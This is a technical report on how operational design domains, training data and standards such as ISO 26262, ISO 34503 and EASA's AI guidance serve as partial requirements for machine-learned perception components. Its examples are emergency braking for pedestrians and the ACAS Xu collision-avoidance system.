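# Operational Design Domains and Training Datasets as Requirements for Machine Learning Components

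## Why a trained component lacks a complete written specification

Requirements engineering is the work of figuring out what a system has to do, writing it down, and later checking the product against it. A requirement states what somebody wants to be true in the world, for instance that a car does not run into pedestrians. A specification is narrower and defines the required output for each input the machine can receive, precisely enough for a tester to say pass or fail. The implementation is the code and hardware that produce the output. Programmers used to write nearly all implementations by hand, working from a specification. A learned component gets its behavior from training on data, and its developers may never have written down what it should do for each input. Much of what the requirements document used to contain is then found in the stated operating conditions, the training data,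 and the instructions for the people who label that data.

For example, a car might have automatic emergency braking for city streets, at speeds up to 50 km/h. A camera behind the windshield sends images to a pedestrian detector. The detector is a perception model, a learned component that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 20 m ahead". A second component, written by hand, uses that statement to determine whether to brake, and only this component has a complete written specification.

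### From a safety goal to code

Suppose the engineers assume that 0.3 seconds pass before the brakes bite, and that the car then slows at 8 m/s². A car moving at v metres per second needs this many metres to stop:

d = 0.3v + v²/16

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, that comes to about 16 m. The braking rule could then be to brake if the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path at distance d or less, and not to brake otherwise. For a pedestrian who stands still, the rule is complete because every combination of speed and reported distance has exactly one right answer. At 50 km/h, a tester can expect braking at a reported distance of 15 m and none at 25 m. If the program gets either case wrong, the fault is in the code. The rule may still be a bad one, since a car on a wet road may not be able to decelerate at 8 m/s², but that would be a flaw in the specification, which debugging the code can't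 fix.

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, dates from 2011 and organizes a development process around rules of this kind. Engineers begin with hazardous events, such as a car braking hard for no reason with a truck close behind. *Risk Management Core* (2024), by Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, explains that engineers classify each event by the severity of the possible harm, by exposure to the situation, and by how well the people involved can control it. Together, these classes determine an integrity level, from A to D, which sets how rigorous the later work must be. Engineers also write a safety goal for each event and refine it into a functional concept, a technical concept that divides the job between hardware and software, software requirements, an architecture, modules and finally code. They draw these steps as the left arm of a V. The right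 arm holds the tests, from module tests at the bottom to validation against the safety goals at the top, so engineers can trace a failed module test to the goal it endangers.

Each step in refining a requirement takes some knowledge of the world. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) works through a goal that forbids unintended emergency braking. Testing that goal requires a definition of "unintended", and the obvious one, "no obstacle detected", already involves a theory about when braking is justified. Such theories can fail even in old and simple systems. Airbag designers equated an accident with an acceleration above some threshold. When a pothole produced the same acceleration, the code fired the airbag, as its specification required, and the resulting accident reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009.

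### Where the chain breaks

Developers instead produce the pedestrian detector through supervised training. They collect images, and people mark the correct answer on each, such as a box around every pedestrian. The model is a function with millions of adjustable numbers. An algorithm repeatedly runs it on the images, measures how far its output is from the marked answers, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The resulting function does well on those images and, the developers hope, on others like them, but nobody has written a rule for what a pedestrian looks like.

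The developers could not have written a complete specification of the detector. Like the braking rule, it would have to state necessary and sufficient conditions, meaning properties of the pixels that hold for every image with a pedestrian and for no image without one. A two-megapixel color image holds about six million values, and the person in it may be crouching, pushing a stroller, half hidden behind a van, or only a picture on the side of a bus.

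Spanfelner and colleagues, who worked at the certifier TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, describe the difficulty in terms of the V model. They call a recognition problem like this one underspecified because engineers know that every input has a right answer but have that answer only for samples. Thousands of hours of classified driving video still cover only a small fraction of the possible situations, and nothing specifies the answer for the rest. The sample data serve as a partial specification, which leaves a gap in the chain between the goals about braking and the learning algorithm. That algorithm is general-purpose and would look much the same if the task were sorting fruit.

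The incomplete specification also limits what tests can show. A module test can show that the artificial neurons compute correctly, but not that the model detects pedestrians. A model that reproduces its training samples is correct with respect to them, so when it later misses a person, the software engineer cannot point to a line of code that violates a requirement. Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that developers have to validate the system statistically against the safety goal and accept a residual error rate.

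Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, go further and suggest that perception may be unspecifiable in principle. They cite psychological work indicating that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", which also depend on examples. This claim is stronger but has less support, since it rests on a single review article. Safety engineering hardly needs it, because the specification is incomplete as long as nobody has produced a rule that defines a pedestrian, even if such a rule is possible.

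A trained network is itself a very long rule about pixels, but that rule is the implementation, and checking an implementation against itself finds no errors. Engineers can still specify some of what the component should do. Salay and colleagues point out that "identify pedestrians" is a good high-level requirement, which engineers can trace to a hazard, and that they can write requirements for the data and verify them. Partial specifications also exist. If no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, a developer can reject detections of anything taller. This condition is necessary but far from sufficient, since it rules out lamp posts but not mailboxes.

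In *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, Rahimi (2019) appealed to requirements engineers to take up this problem. Developers use machine learning for concepts that are hard to specify, and the missing specification then makes safety harder to assess. The paper proposes writing out the concepts of the domain and extracting a generally accepted benchmark for "pedestrian", which developers could use to look for gaps in a dataset and in the model trained on it. It is a position paper and suggests an approach more than it reports results.

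Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, still warn that traditional approaches to safety requirements may fit machine learning badly. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) addresses the lack of specifications for learned modules with a substitute, the "perception contract". Here h(x, e) denotes what the perception software reports when the true state is x and the environment is e. A contract M assigns to each x a set of possible reports, wide enough to contain h(x, e) for every e in a stated range of environments. Engineers can then analyze the controller against M instead of h. They check whether M is wide enough using recorded inputs and outputs, because h is too complicated to check any other way. The contract therefore describes the component's observed behavior and still depends on examples.

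For *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry, for about an hour each. One treated predictive power as a functional requirement, which sets a numeric target in place of a written rule, but said that customers do not understand the numbers. Another pointed out that if 10% of records contain errors, a program that always answers "no error" is 90% accurate. Accuracy can mislead in the same way for a pedestrian detector, since most of any street image contains no pedestrian. Recall, the share of real cases that the model finds, reveals the problem. The interviewees also raised explainability, discrimination and the law on personal data. They disagreed about data requirements. One valued diversity of examples over quantity, while another thought it pointless to specify any requirements for data: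 "You could try, but it won't help".

Vogelsang and Borg disagree with that last view and want requirements engineers to specify how data are collected and what ranges they cover. They also observe that data scientists now make many decisions that require knowledge of the customer's business, such as which records count as outliers. Four interviews are too few to establish how common any of this is, and they left engineers of safety-critical systems for a later study.

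### A learned component with a full specification

A trained component can also have a specification. The neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, are an example.

The system gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers described an encounter between two aircraft by seven variables, including the distance, the speeds and the previous advisory. They then used dynamic programming to compute a score for every advisory in every situation on a grid, and the aircraft takes the advisory with the best score. This table of scores is the specification. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, counted 120 million grid points and 600 million scores, which fill more than 2 GB. Older certified avionics would need something below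 about 120 MB, so the researchers trained a network to imitate the table.

A network trained with an ordinary squared-error loss matched the table's turning advisories in only 72–74% of cases, because the best and second-best scores are often close and a small error can reverse their order. Julian and colleagues therefore penalized the network more heavily for scoring the best advisory too low or another one too high, and agreement on turns rose to 90–94%. The finished network took up 2.4 MB and disagreed with the table in 2.02% of all states. Nobody can calculate such a disagreement rate for a pedestrian detector, because no table gives the correct output for every possible image.

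Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, confirmed that the specification is complete in the strict sense that every state on the grid has exactly one advisory. They also tested five of the 45 smaller networks that most researchers use as the reference version. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of the states where the correct advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those where it was a turn. Part of the mismatch may come from differences between the tables, since the 2026 tables have nearly 90 million states for each of five previous advisories and the 2018 table had 120 million in all. Either way, these are implementation errors, and an engineer can list them one by one. Boniol and colleagues then compressed each table from 944 MB to under 3 MB with a decision diagram that reproduces every advisory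 exactly, so learning was a convenience here that another method could replace.

A trained component lacks a complete written specification when developers chose learning because no one could write the rule, as is usually the case in perception. If they chose learning for another reason, the component may still have one.

ACAS Xu also shows that a specification can cover every case and still be wrong. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had fewer near mid-air collisions than the table it imitated, about 1.27 per 10,000 encounters against 1.55. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smoother behavior between grid points. When Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against ten properties that earlier researchers had formulated for the networks, four failed in at least one table, so either those properties or the tables misstate what a safe system should do.

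### Specification insufficiency and performance insufficiency

For cars, the vocabulary for this comes from ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality". It leaves malfunctions to ISO 26262 and covers harm that vehicles cause when nothing in them has broken, a concern ISO (2022) calls especially relevant to machine learning. ISO has listed the standard as due for revision since October 2025.

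A specification insufficiency is an incomplete or wrong specification that contributes to hazardous behavior. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives the example of a detection range that does not suit the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is supposed to work. If the engineers in the city-braking example had specified a detection range of 12 m, a car that needs 16 m to stop would hit people even if its detector reported them as required. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation that contributes to hazardous behavior even though the specification is correct. In the braking example, this would occur if the engineers specified a sufficient range but the detector missed too many of the people within it.

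Both insufficiencies can exist for years without causing hazardous behavior. A triggering condition is the circumstance in the world that makes an insufficiency cause such behavior. For a missed pedestrian, Czarnecki and Kuwajima include in the condition both the person and whatever else contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or unusual clothing. The same analysis applies to components that are not learned. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) applies it to a path planner that solves an optimization problem and involves no training. The pothole that fired the airbag also fits the definition of a triggering condition, although ISO 21448 excludes airbags because engineers already know how to verify them.

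With a learned detector, though, it becomes hard to tell a performance insufficiency from a specification insufficiency. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) reports simulated tests of pedestrian detection for braking. With fog set to 50%, the detector consistently missed children but detected adults, sometimes late. There were only five fog runs for each type of pedestrian, and the detector had also done poorly with children in other conditions, so fog probably worsened a fault triggered by their small size. If the requirements had named children and fog, this would be a performance insufficiency. If they had mentioned only "pedestrians", engineers could equally blame the specification. If children in fog were specified only by a handful of images in the training set, engineers could defend either label.

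## How an operational design domain is written down

Developers usually state whether a system has to cope with fog in its operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard in which the engineering society SAE International defines levels of driving automation. J3016 defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is specifically designed. These conditions can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and road or traffic characteristics that must be present or absent. Automatic emergency braking is strictly outside the scope of J3016 because it intervenes only momentarily, but engineers can write down its operating conditions in the same way.

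An ODD describes the conditions that developers had in mind, which may differ from the ones that occur. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), also known as ISO 34503, defines two terms for the actual conditions. The "target operational domain" is the conditions in the place where the system will have to work, and the "current operational domain" is the conditions around the vehicle right now. Suppose the engineers leave fog out of the braking system's ODD and the manufacturer sells the car in Hamburg. Fog is then part of the target domain. On a foggy morning it is also part of the current domain, and the car is outside its ODD, which has not changed. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and tool vendors that develops data formats, warns in a concept paper that people often confuse the ODD with the real world. ASAM also notes that a highway feature for day and night has a single ODD that includes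 both.

ISO 34503 is inconsistent about whether the ODD or the target domain is usually larger. It describes the target domain as often larger, but shortly afterwards sets the expectation that the ODD contains all of it. A buyer would want the ODD to contain the whole target domain, because otherwise the vehicle will meet conditions that its developers did not design for and will need a safe way to deal with them.

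A list of scenarios can't replace an ODD, because a scenario also includes what people and vehicles do. A lit side street with parked cars is part of the braking system's ODD. Adding a child who runs out between two of the cars, 12 m ahead, makes it a scenario. The same street allows endless scenarios, so no list can contain them all. An ODD lets engineers classify any scenario as inside, outside or at the boundary. ISO 34503 recommends testing all three kinds, including whether the system can be switched on where it should not operate.

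### The attribute tree

The common vocabulary for these conditions began with a British document, PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020). It arranged operating conditions as a tree with three main branches. Three years later, the international standard ISO 34503 adopted the tree with some changes. The British standards body then rewrote PAS 1883 as a guide to applying ISO 34503 (BSI, *Operational design domain*, 2025).

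The first branch, scenery, holds everything with a fixed location: zones such as school zones, the drivable area, junctions, structures such as tunnels and pedestrian crossings, buildings and street lights, and temporary features such as road works. A drawbridge is scenery even though it opens, because it stays in the same place. The drivable area has the most detail, with entries for road type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. For the surface, PAS 1883 lists the material, damage such as potholes, and conditions such as ice, standing water and fallen leaves.

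Environmental conditions cover wind, rain, snow, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, and illumination. They also include connectivity, meaning the radio and satellite signals that some vehicles rely on. The remaining branch, dynamic elements, covers the density and flow of traffic, the kinds of road users, and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

Naming an attribute in the tree includes everything beneath it, which keeps the ODD short but can commit engineers to more than they intended. An ODD that includes "rainfall" without qualification also includes a cloudburst of more than 100 mm/h, so a developer whose system copes only with light rain has to write "light rain" and give the limit. ISO 34503 counts horse riders as vulnerable road users, so an ODD that includes vulnerable road users without exceptions also includes horse riders.

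### Conditions that nobody mentioned

Few engineers will write a statement about every entry in the tree, so an ODD needs a rule for the entries they skip. A restrictive ODD excludes those entries, while a permissive one includes them. ASAM's concept paper illustrates the difference with a blank ODD, which contains no statements. If the blank ODD is restrictive, the system may not operate anywhere, whereas a permissive one allows it to operate in every condition in the tree.

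The argument for the restrictive rule follows from J3016. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020) argues that developers are unlikely to have designed a system specifically for something they did not foresee. ASAM also recommends the restrictive rule as the default, although it considers the permissive rule useful for broad ODDs. The permissive rule is especially risky for numerical limits. If an ODD that uses it doesn't specify a lane width, the ODD includes lanes 1.5 m wide, which are too narrow for an ordinary car.

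A restrictive ODD includes light rain only if it contains a statement such as "we allow light rain." The names are a little confusing because that statement sounds permissive.

The restrictive rule can put a condition outside the ODD even when the tree has no entry for it, which matters when people argue about responsibility after an accident. But the rule does not help the car detect that it has left the ODD. A program that compares current conditions with the ODD has no entry to check, so it will report that the car is still inside. For the same reason, ASAM treats an ODD as complete only with respect to a given tree, since the tree itself can never be complete.

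### From sentences to machine-readable formats

PAS 1883 contains two sample ODDs, each written once as a checklist and once in stock sentences. A checklist is easy to fill in but has no room for a dependency such as "motorways, but only without rain". Sentences can express the dependency, but they can also contain unnoticed mistakes. One sample allows curves with a "radius of curvature" below 1/500 m, which is literally 2 mm. The intended limit was presumably a curvature of up to 1/500 per metre, or a radius of at least 500 m. The other sample comes from a vehicle trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. Its checklist allows standing water in "small depths only", without giving a number, while the corresponding sentence sets no limit on depth at all.

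Machine-readable formats are meant to reduce this kind of trouble. The main one is ASAM OpenODD. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 on April 3, 2025, which was still current in April 2026. The standard defines a common data model and lets engineers write the ODD as YAML (a plain-text data format), as a spreadsheet, or in ASAM's language for test scenarios. A tool can then translate between these forms. The standard covers driver assistance as well as automated driving, so it would suit the braking example. The same model can describe the target and current domains, so engineers can compare them with the ODD.

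In the concept paper behind the standard, attributes have data types and units, and every condition must be classified as either inside or outside the ODD. In one of the paper's two trial notations, the motorway rule is written "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain". The extra formality allows a program to search a library for matching scenarios, combine two ODDs, or look for contradictions.

The paper also compares a vehicle's ODD with the conditions a city expects. The vehicle can handle traffic of up to medium density, without cyclists, in sun or rain. The city expects dense traffic, fog and snow, and excludes only trucks, so there will be cyclists. The vehicle is therefore not allowed to drive itself there. A naive program would also report a mismatch in speed, because the city lists 60 km/h and the vehicle's ODD lists 50. The format makes these numbers comparable, but someone still has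 to know that the mismatch is harmless because the city's figure describes the traffic a vehicle must cope with, while the vehicle's figure is its own top speed.

### The braking example as a set

The concept paper compares an ODD to a database query that returns every situation inside it. In mathematical terms, the ODD is a set. Each attribute is a dimension with a range of allowed values, and constraints remove some of the combinations. For the city-braking example, the engineers might choose four attributes:

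| Attribute | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Road type | radial road, distributor road, minor road, shared space |
| Speed band | up to 20 km/h; above 20 and up to 30 km/h; above 30 and up to 50 km/h |
| Lighting | day (above 2,000 lux); low ambient light (1 to 2,000 lux); night (below 1 lux) |
| Rain | none; light (below 2.5 mm/h); moderate (2.5 to 7.6 mm/h) |

Radial roads are busy roads that lead into the city, and distributor roads connect them to minor streets. In a shared space, cars and pedestrians use the same surface. The lighting and rain bands come from PAS 1883 and aren't always intuitive. Street lamps typically provide several lux, so a lit street at midnight counts as low ambient light, as does a very gloomy afternoon.

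There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations, but the engineers don't want all of them. In a shared space, they allow only the lowest speed band. In moderate rain they exclude the highest band, because a wet road lengthens the stopping distance. If the car can slow at only 5 m/s² instead of 8, it needs about 23 m to stop from 50 km/h, well beyond the 16 m on a dry road. From 30 km/h it needs about 9 m. Writing R, V, L and P for the four lists of values, the ODD is

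D = {(r, v, l, p) in R × V × L × P : if r is a shared space, v is the lowest band; if p is moderate rain, v is not the highest band}

The shared-space constraint removes 18 combinations and the rain constraint removes 12. Three of these are the same, so 81 combinations remain.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, define an ODD similarly, as a space of parameters and a list of conditions that a point in that space must satisfy. They consider the ranges of some parameters fairly easy to write down, but the relations between parameters much harder, and nearly impossible to define in advance when they depend on something as complex as weather. This is one reason ODDs written by experts tend to be incomplete.

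Their alternative is to derive the ODD from recorded operation. Every recorded condition xᵢ that belongs to the ODD gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at that point and falls toward 0 farther away. The method then combines them:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

A new condition x lies inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a chosen threshold. For example, if two recorded points contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, α is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If α is too high for a condition known to be unsuitable, the method narrows the functions around that condition until α is low enough.

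Drawing the smallest convex shape around the recorded points would be simpler, but it would misrepresent even the rain constraint. That constraint allows a car to drive at 50 km/h in rain of 2.4 mm/h and at 30 km/h in rain of 7.6 mm/h. The convex shape would also include the midpoint, 40 km/h in rain of 5 mm/h, which the constraint forbids. Christensen and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data and an aviation case. The method can find relations that experts would miss, but only among parameters that people chose to record.

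The braking ODD has this problem too. Suppose a storm has passed and the sun is out. A car approaches at 45 km/h on a minor road that dips under a railway bridge, where 20 cm of water has collected. The car's road type, speed, lighting and rain all have allowed values, so it is inside its ODD, although its tires may lose their grip and the water reflects pedestrians upside down. None of the four attributes, including rain, describes water on the ground. PAS 1883 has entries for standing water and flooded roads, so the engineers could have found this gap by going through the tree. If they had written a restrictive ODD against the whole tree, standing water would be outside it by default. There has since been a robotaxi recall over flooded roads.

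The limit of 2.5 mm/h for light rain has a different defect, which is that the car has no means of measuring it. Rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so PAS 1883 requires anyone who sets a limit to state the period and area over which it applies. The table gives neither. Suppose the engineers add a period and mount an ordinary rain gauge on the roof, with a small bucket that tips after every 0.2 mm of rain. At 2.5 mm/h the bucket tips about once every five minutes, and a car at 50 km/h drives 4 km in that time. The rain sensor behind a windshield is faster, but it detects drops on the glass to control the wipers and does not measure rainfall in millimetres per hour.

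Engineers could instead define the limit by the rain's effect on visibility. Connected Places Catapult compares the two approaches. Physical quantities such as intensity and droplet size relate more directly to what happens in a sensor, but historical records and forecasts rarely contain enough detail about them. Visibility is easier for people to understand, but the same weather affects different sensors differently, so a visibility limit may suit a camera and be of little use for a radar. The braking example has only a camera, so a minimum visibility would probably be the better choice. The engineers would still have to show that the car can estimate visibility, which is part of designing runtime monitors.

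### What the usual lists leave out

The omission of standing water was easy to correct because PAS 1883 already listed it. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, argued that the usual lists omit much that matters, and that validating a self-driving car takes far more than drawing a boundary around the area where it may drive. Their longer list has entries for the ODD that include traffic laws, social norms, temporary rules such as those during a hurricane evacuation, and things that are rare but still in scope, such as toll booths and police traffic stops. They also urged special attention to conditions that matter because of the equipment, such as the minimum light a camera needs.

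Koopman and Fratrik's separate list of objects includes street dining, funeral processions, farm animals and spilled cargo. The events they mention include civilians directing traffic and the use of parking chairs. In some American cities, residents shovel snow out of a parking space and then reserve it with a chair. A car may detect the chair but fail to recognize that it is expected to leave the space empty.

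Infrastructure can also fail or change. A power cut may turn off every traffic light in a district, or a road crew may move a lane that the car's map still shows in its old place. Koopman and Fratrik's list includes the road infrastructure and how current the vehicle's data about it is. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, guidance for safety engineers, identifies infrastructure and communication as the parts of the list that stand out from others.

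Standards have since taken up some of this. PAS 1883 has entries for animals, emergency vehicles, refuse collection, temporary signs and loss of satellite positioning. ISO 34503 added mobile work zones and blurred lane markings, and allows a time limit within an attribute, such as heavy rain for up to two minutes. BSI's rewritten guide, *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, includes in its scope further attributes for types of motor vehicle and vulnerable road users. The 2020 tree had no entry for local customs, traffic lights that are out of order, or the age of a map. Both standards allow developers to extend the tree, but someone must first notice that an entry is missing.

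Not everything on the longer list belongs in an ODD. Connected Places Catapult suggests that a "reasonable" ODD contains only conditions that can be predicted before the vehicle commits to entering them. Developers can exclude roads after dark because they know when the sun sets, but they can't reasonably exclude being overtaken on a multi-lane highway, because another driver may do it at any moment. Parking chairs and cargo spills are also unpredictable. If the car drives in a city where they occur, its developers must specify how it should respond, and leaving these hazards out of the ODD only hides the missing requirement. Koopman and Fratrik fit this view in that they list objects and events separately from the ODD. Their objection is therefore strongest against developers who treat a finished ODD as a complete set of requirements.

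It is harder to judge how much the omissions matter in practice. Koopman and Fratrik listed factors they had found relevant but did not measure how often each one causes trouble, and they expected the list to be incomplete. ISO 34503 also states that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence in the place of use. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) note a more basic limitation: these descriptions rest on what humans understand to vary. A learned component may be sensitive to something no human would think to list.

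### Narrow and broad domains

If long lists are never complete, developers can instead try to narrow the domain until they can test it properly. Limiting the braking system to daylight without rain would leave only 10 of the 81 combinations. Adding a road-surface attribute with the values dry, wet and standing water, all allowed everywhere, would instead increase the original 81 combinations to 243. Each combination still contains countless different scenes, so these numbers understate the testing required.

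The narrow system would be much less useful because it would be off at dusk and in the dark, when drivers find it hardest to see pedestrians and could most use the help. *Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains* (2023) discusses metrics for ODDs, such as the percentage of a road network that an ODD covers. For emergency braking, the share of pedestrian collisions that happen inside the ODD would be more informative, because including a quiet street in sunshine raises the percentage covered but may add little to safety.

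Operators of fully automated vehicles often narrow the domain with a geofence, a boundary on the map. This lets them examine every road inside it and avoid preparing for features that none of those roads have. Connected Places Catapult accepts geofences as part of an ODD but not as the whole of one. A geofence does not restrict the weather in which a vehicle operates, and a rule such as "no rural roads at night" would need separate maps for day and night. Roads also change, so the ODD should state which changes inside the geofence are acceptable.

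The smaller the ODD, the more often a vehicle in ordinary use will reach its edge, and each time the vehicle must detect this and respond safely. ISO 34503 allows developers to enlarge or reduce the ODD as they learn more, so it is reasonable to start small. But reducing the ODD saves work only if the vehicle can detect the new edge. If the engineers removed moderate rain from the braking ODD, they would still have to test the 21 combinations that include it, because the car can't distinguish 2.4 mm/h of rain from 2.6 and would keep braking for pedestrians in moderate rain.

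## How a system's operating conditions become limits on a model's inputs

The ODD in the city-braking example limits rain in millimetres per hour, but the pedestrian detector receives only an image. Rain changes that image by leaving drops on the windshield, causing reflections on the road and lowering contrast. The car's ODD doesn't specify which images the detector must handle, so someone has to work out what images the allowed conditions produce and then state limits for them.

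### From rain to pixels

Suppose the camera's images are 1,920 pixels wide and cover an angle of 60 degrees. Near the center of the image, an object of size s at distance r measures about 1,660 × s/r pixels. The ODD allows driving at 50 km/h in light rain, and in those conditions the car may need 23 m to stop. A child 1.1 m tall is about 80 pixels tall at that distance. Together, the limits on speed and rain require the detector to find pedestrians as small as 80 pixels tall.

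Darkness lengthens the camera's exposure time, which blurs the image when the car turns. If the camera needs 20 milliseconds per image at night and the car turns into a side street at 20 degrees per second, the scene shifts by 0.4 degrees during the exposure, or about 12 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 16 m away is 52 pixels across, so the blur is more than a fifth of the person's width.

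For fog and heavy rain, engineers can start from visibility. Under one common definition, visibility V is the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains. If the air is equally murky everywhere, the share of contrast that remains at distance r is

c = 0.05^(r/V)

At a visibility of 100 m, the child at 23 m keeps half of the original contrast, and at a visibility of 50 m, a quarter. Conversely, if tests show that the detector needs at least half the original contrast, the car's ODD must require a visibility of at least 100 m.

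Drops on the glass are harder to handle. A drop 3 mm wide and 5 cm in front of the lens disturbs a patch about 100 pixels wide, twice the width of the pedestrian at 16 m. Whether a drop is there depends on the wipers as well as the rainfall, and a passing truck can spray the windshield after the rain has stopped.

The two sets of limits therefore don't match entry by entry. Blur can come from darkness, a drop on the lens or poor focus, but the braking ODD has no entry for focus. The detector's limits need one, along with entries for image noise and the camera's mounting angle. Conversely, a single image does not show the car's speed, so speed affects the detector only through things such as size and blur in the image.

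Geometric conditions are the easiest to translate into limits on a model's inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) studies a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Its operational design domain (ODD) requires the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and at most 4 degrees to either side of the approach path, and also limits the aircraft's vertical angle and orientation. Engineers can use these limits to calculate where the runway will appear in the image and what shape it will have. The ODD's other conditions, such as a fully visible runway with distinctive markings and clear daylight, already describe what the camera should see.

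### A separate domain for the learned component

In European aviation guidance, translating a system's operating conditions into limits on a model's inputs is an explicit step. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second issue of its concept paper on artificial intelligence in March 2024 (EASA, 2026). As Christensen and colleagues explain, the concept paper uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the aircraft or system and "ODD" only for those of the learned component. Developers have to define the component's parameters and trace them to the system's parameters where they can. They also have to specify data quality requirements, confirm that the ODD and the datasets are appropriate, and verify that the trained model is stable across the whole ODD.

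EASA's terms are easy to confuse with the automotive ones. In J3016, the ODD applies to a driving automation system or one of its features, while in EASA's guidance it applies to a component. EASA's "operational domain" also differs from the "target operational domain" of ISO 34503, which describes the place of use. In the rest of this report, "ODD" on its own still means the system's conditions.

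EASA published a proposed third issue of its guidance on June 3, 2026, and gave the public ten weeks to comment. The new issue would add reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA has also begun to turn the guidance into rules by proposing detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025.

The aviation industry is writing its own standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, calls ED-324. The standard is behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation from August 2025, gave a publication target of June 2026. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. That June, EUROCAE (2026) still described the standard as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web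 page, listed it as a draft in late October, with a new target of December 31, 2026.

The draft defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models together with the data processing they need, which developers treat as a single entity for assurance. Where the input limits apply depends on what the constituent includes. For example, the braking system may have software that brightens dark images. If the engineers include this software in the constituent, the brightness limit applies to the image before correction. If they leave it out, the limit applies to the corrected image, and the brightening software needs its own requirements.

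SAE International and EUROCAE restrict the first issue of their standard to models that learn from labeled examples and do not change in service. They also exclude functions that need assurance level A or B. Aviation levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, whereas in ISO 26262 A is the least strict level. Even after publication, the standard will not cover a learned component whose failure could directly cause a crash.

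Input limits are much easier to write when people control how the images are taken. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper on railways by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, includes an example from the French research program Confiance.AI of a model for finding defects in images of welds. Experts set limits on the brightness of the image, the rotation of the part (−30 to +30 degrees) and its displacement (up to 5 mm). Someone photographing a weld can presumably adjust the lamp and move the part, but nobody can position a pedestrian that way.

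The 5 mm limit applies to the part, so the corresponding number of pixels depends on the part's distance from the camera. Setting each range separately also allows every combination of values, such as the darkest allowed image with the largest rotation and displacement, and the experts would have to confirm that the model can handle them. An image can also satisfy all the limits but show a kind of weld that was not in the model's training data.

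The German rail specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004, published in May 2025, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the domain for which developers designed a given AI system or one of its features. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railways so far use AI only where safety does not depend on it. They also warn that each retraining may require a change to the ODD, which is slow and costly.

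### Deriving the domain from recorded conditions

When experts can't state the limits, they can try to infer them from data. The method that Christensen and colleagues proposed in January 2026, which places a bell-shaped function around every recorded condition, needs records that somebody has sorted into valid and invalid. It then works in four steps:

1. Set aside some of the valid records at random. Among the rest, merge any that differ by less than the recording resolution, so that a car parked for an hour does not count thousands of times.
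2. Choose the widths. If d is the median distance from a record to its nearest neighbor and N is the number of records, the widest functions have a width of d × √(ln N), or about 2.6d for 1,000 records. Isolated records get narrower functions, so one odd measurement cannot enlarge the domain by much.
3. Narrow the functions near invalid records until the combined score α there is low enough.
4. Use the records from step 1 to set the threshold. With 99 of them and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

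The output is a score for any condition and a threshold that separates conditions inside the operational design domain from those outside it. A new valid condition has at most a 10% chance of falling below the threshold, provided it comes from the same source as the records in step 1. This limit is not guaranteed if the manufacturer records data in one city and sells the car in another.

The aviation test used two simplified collision-avoidance systems related to ACAS Xu, one for vertical and one for horizontal maneuvers. The researchers had 622,110 recorded states for the first and 385,925 for the second. Because they knew the true domains, they could check the result on a million new points for each system. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the true domain. But with the 10% tolerance, it rejected 41% of the valid points in the vertical case and 54% in the horizontal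 one. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the new points were spread over the whole domain and the recorded states didn't cover large parts of it.

The new method was good at excluding gaps in the data. The researchers removed all states in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and within 8 seconds of their closest approach. The smallest convex shape around the remaining records included 55% of test points from this gap. The new method accepted 4.2%, and only 0.55% when it was also given examples from the gap labeled as invalid.

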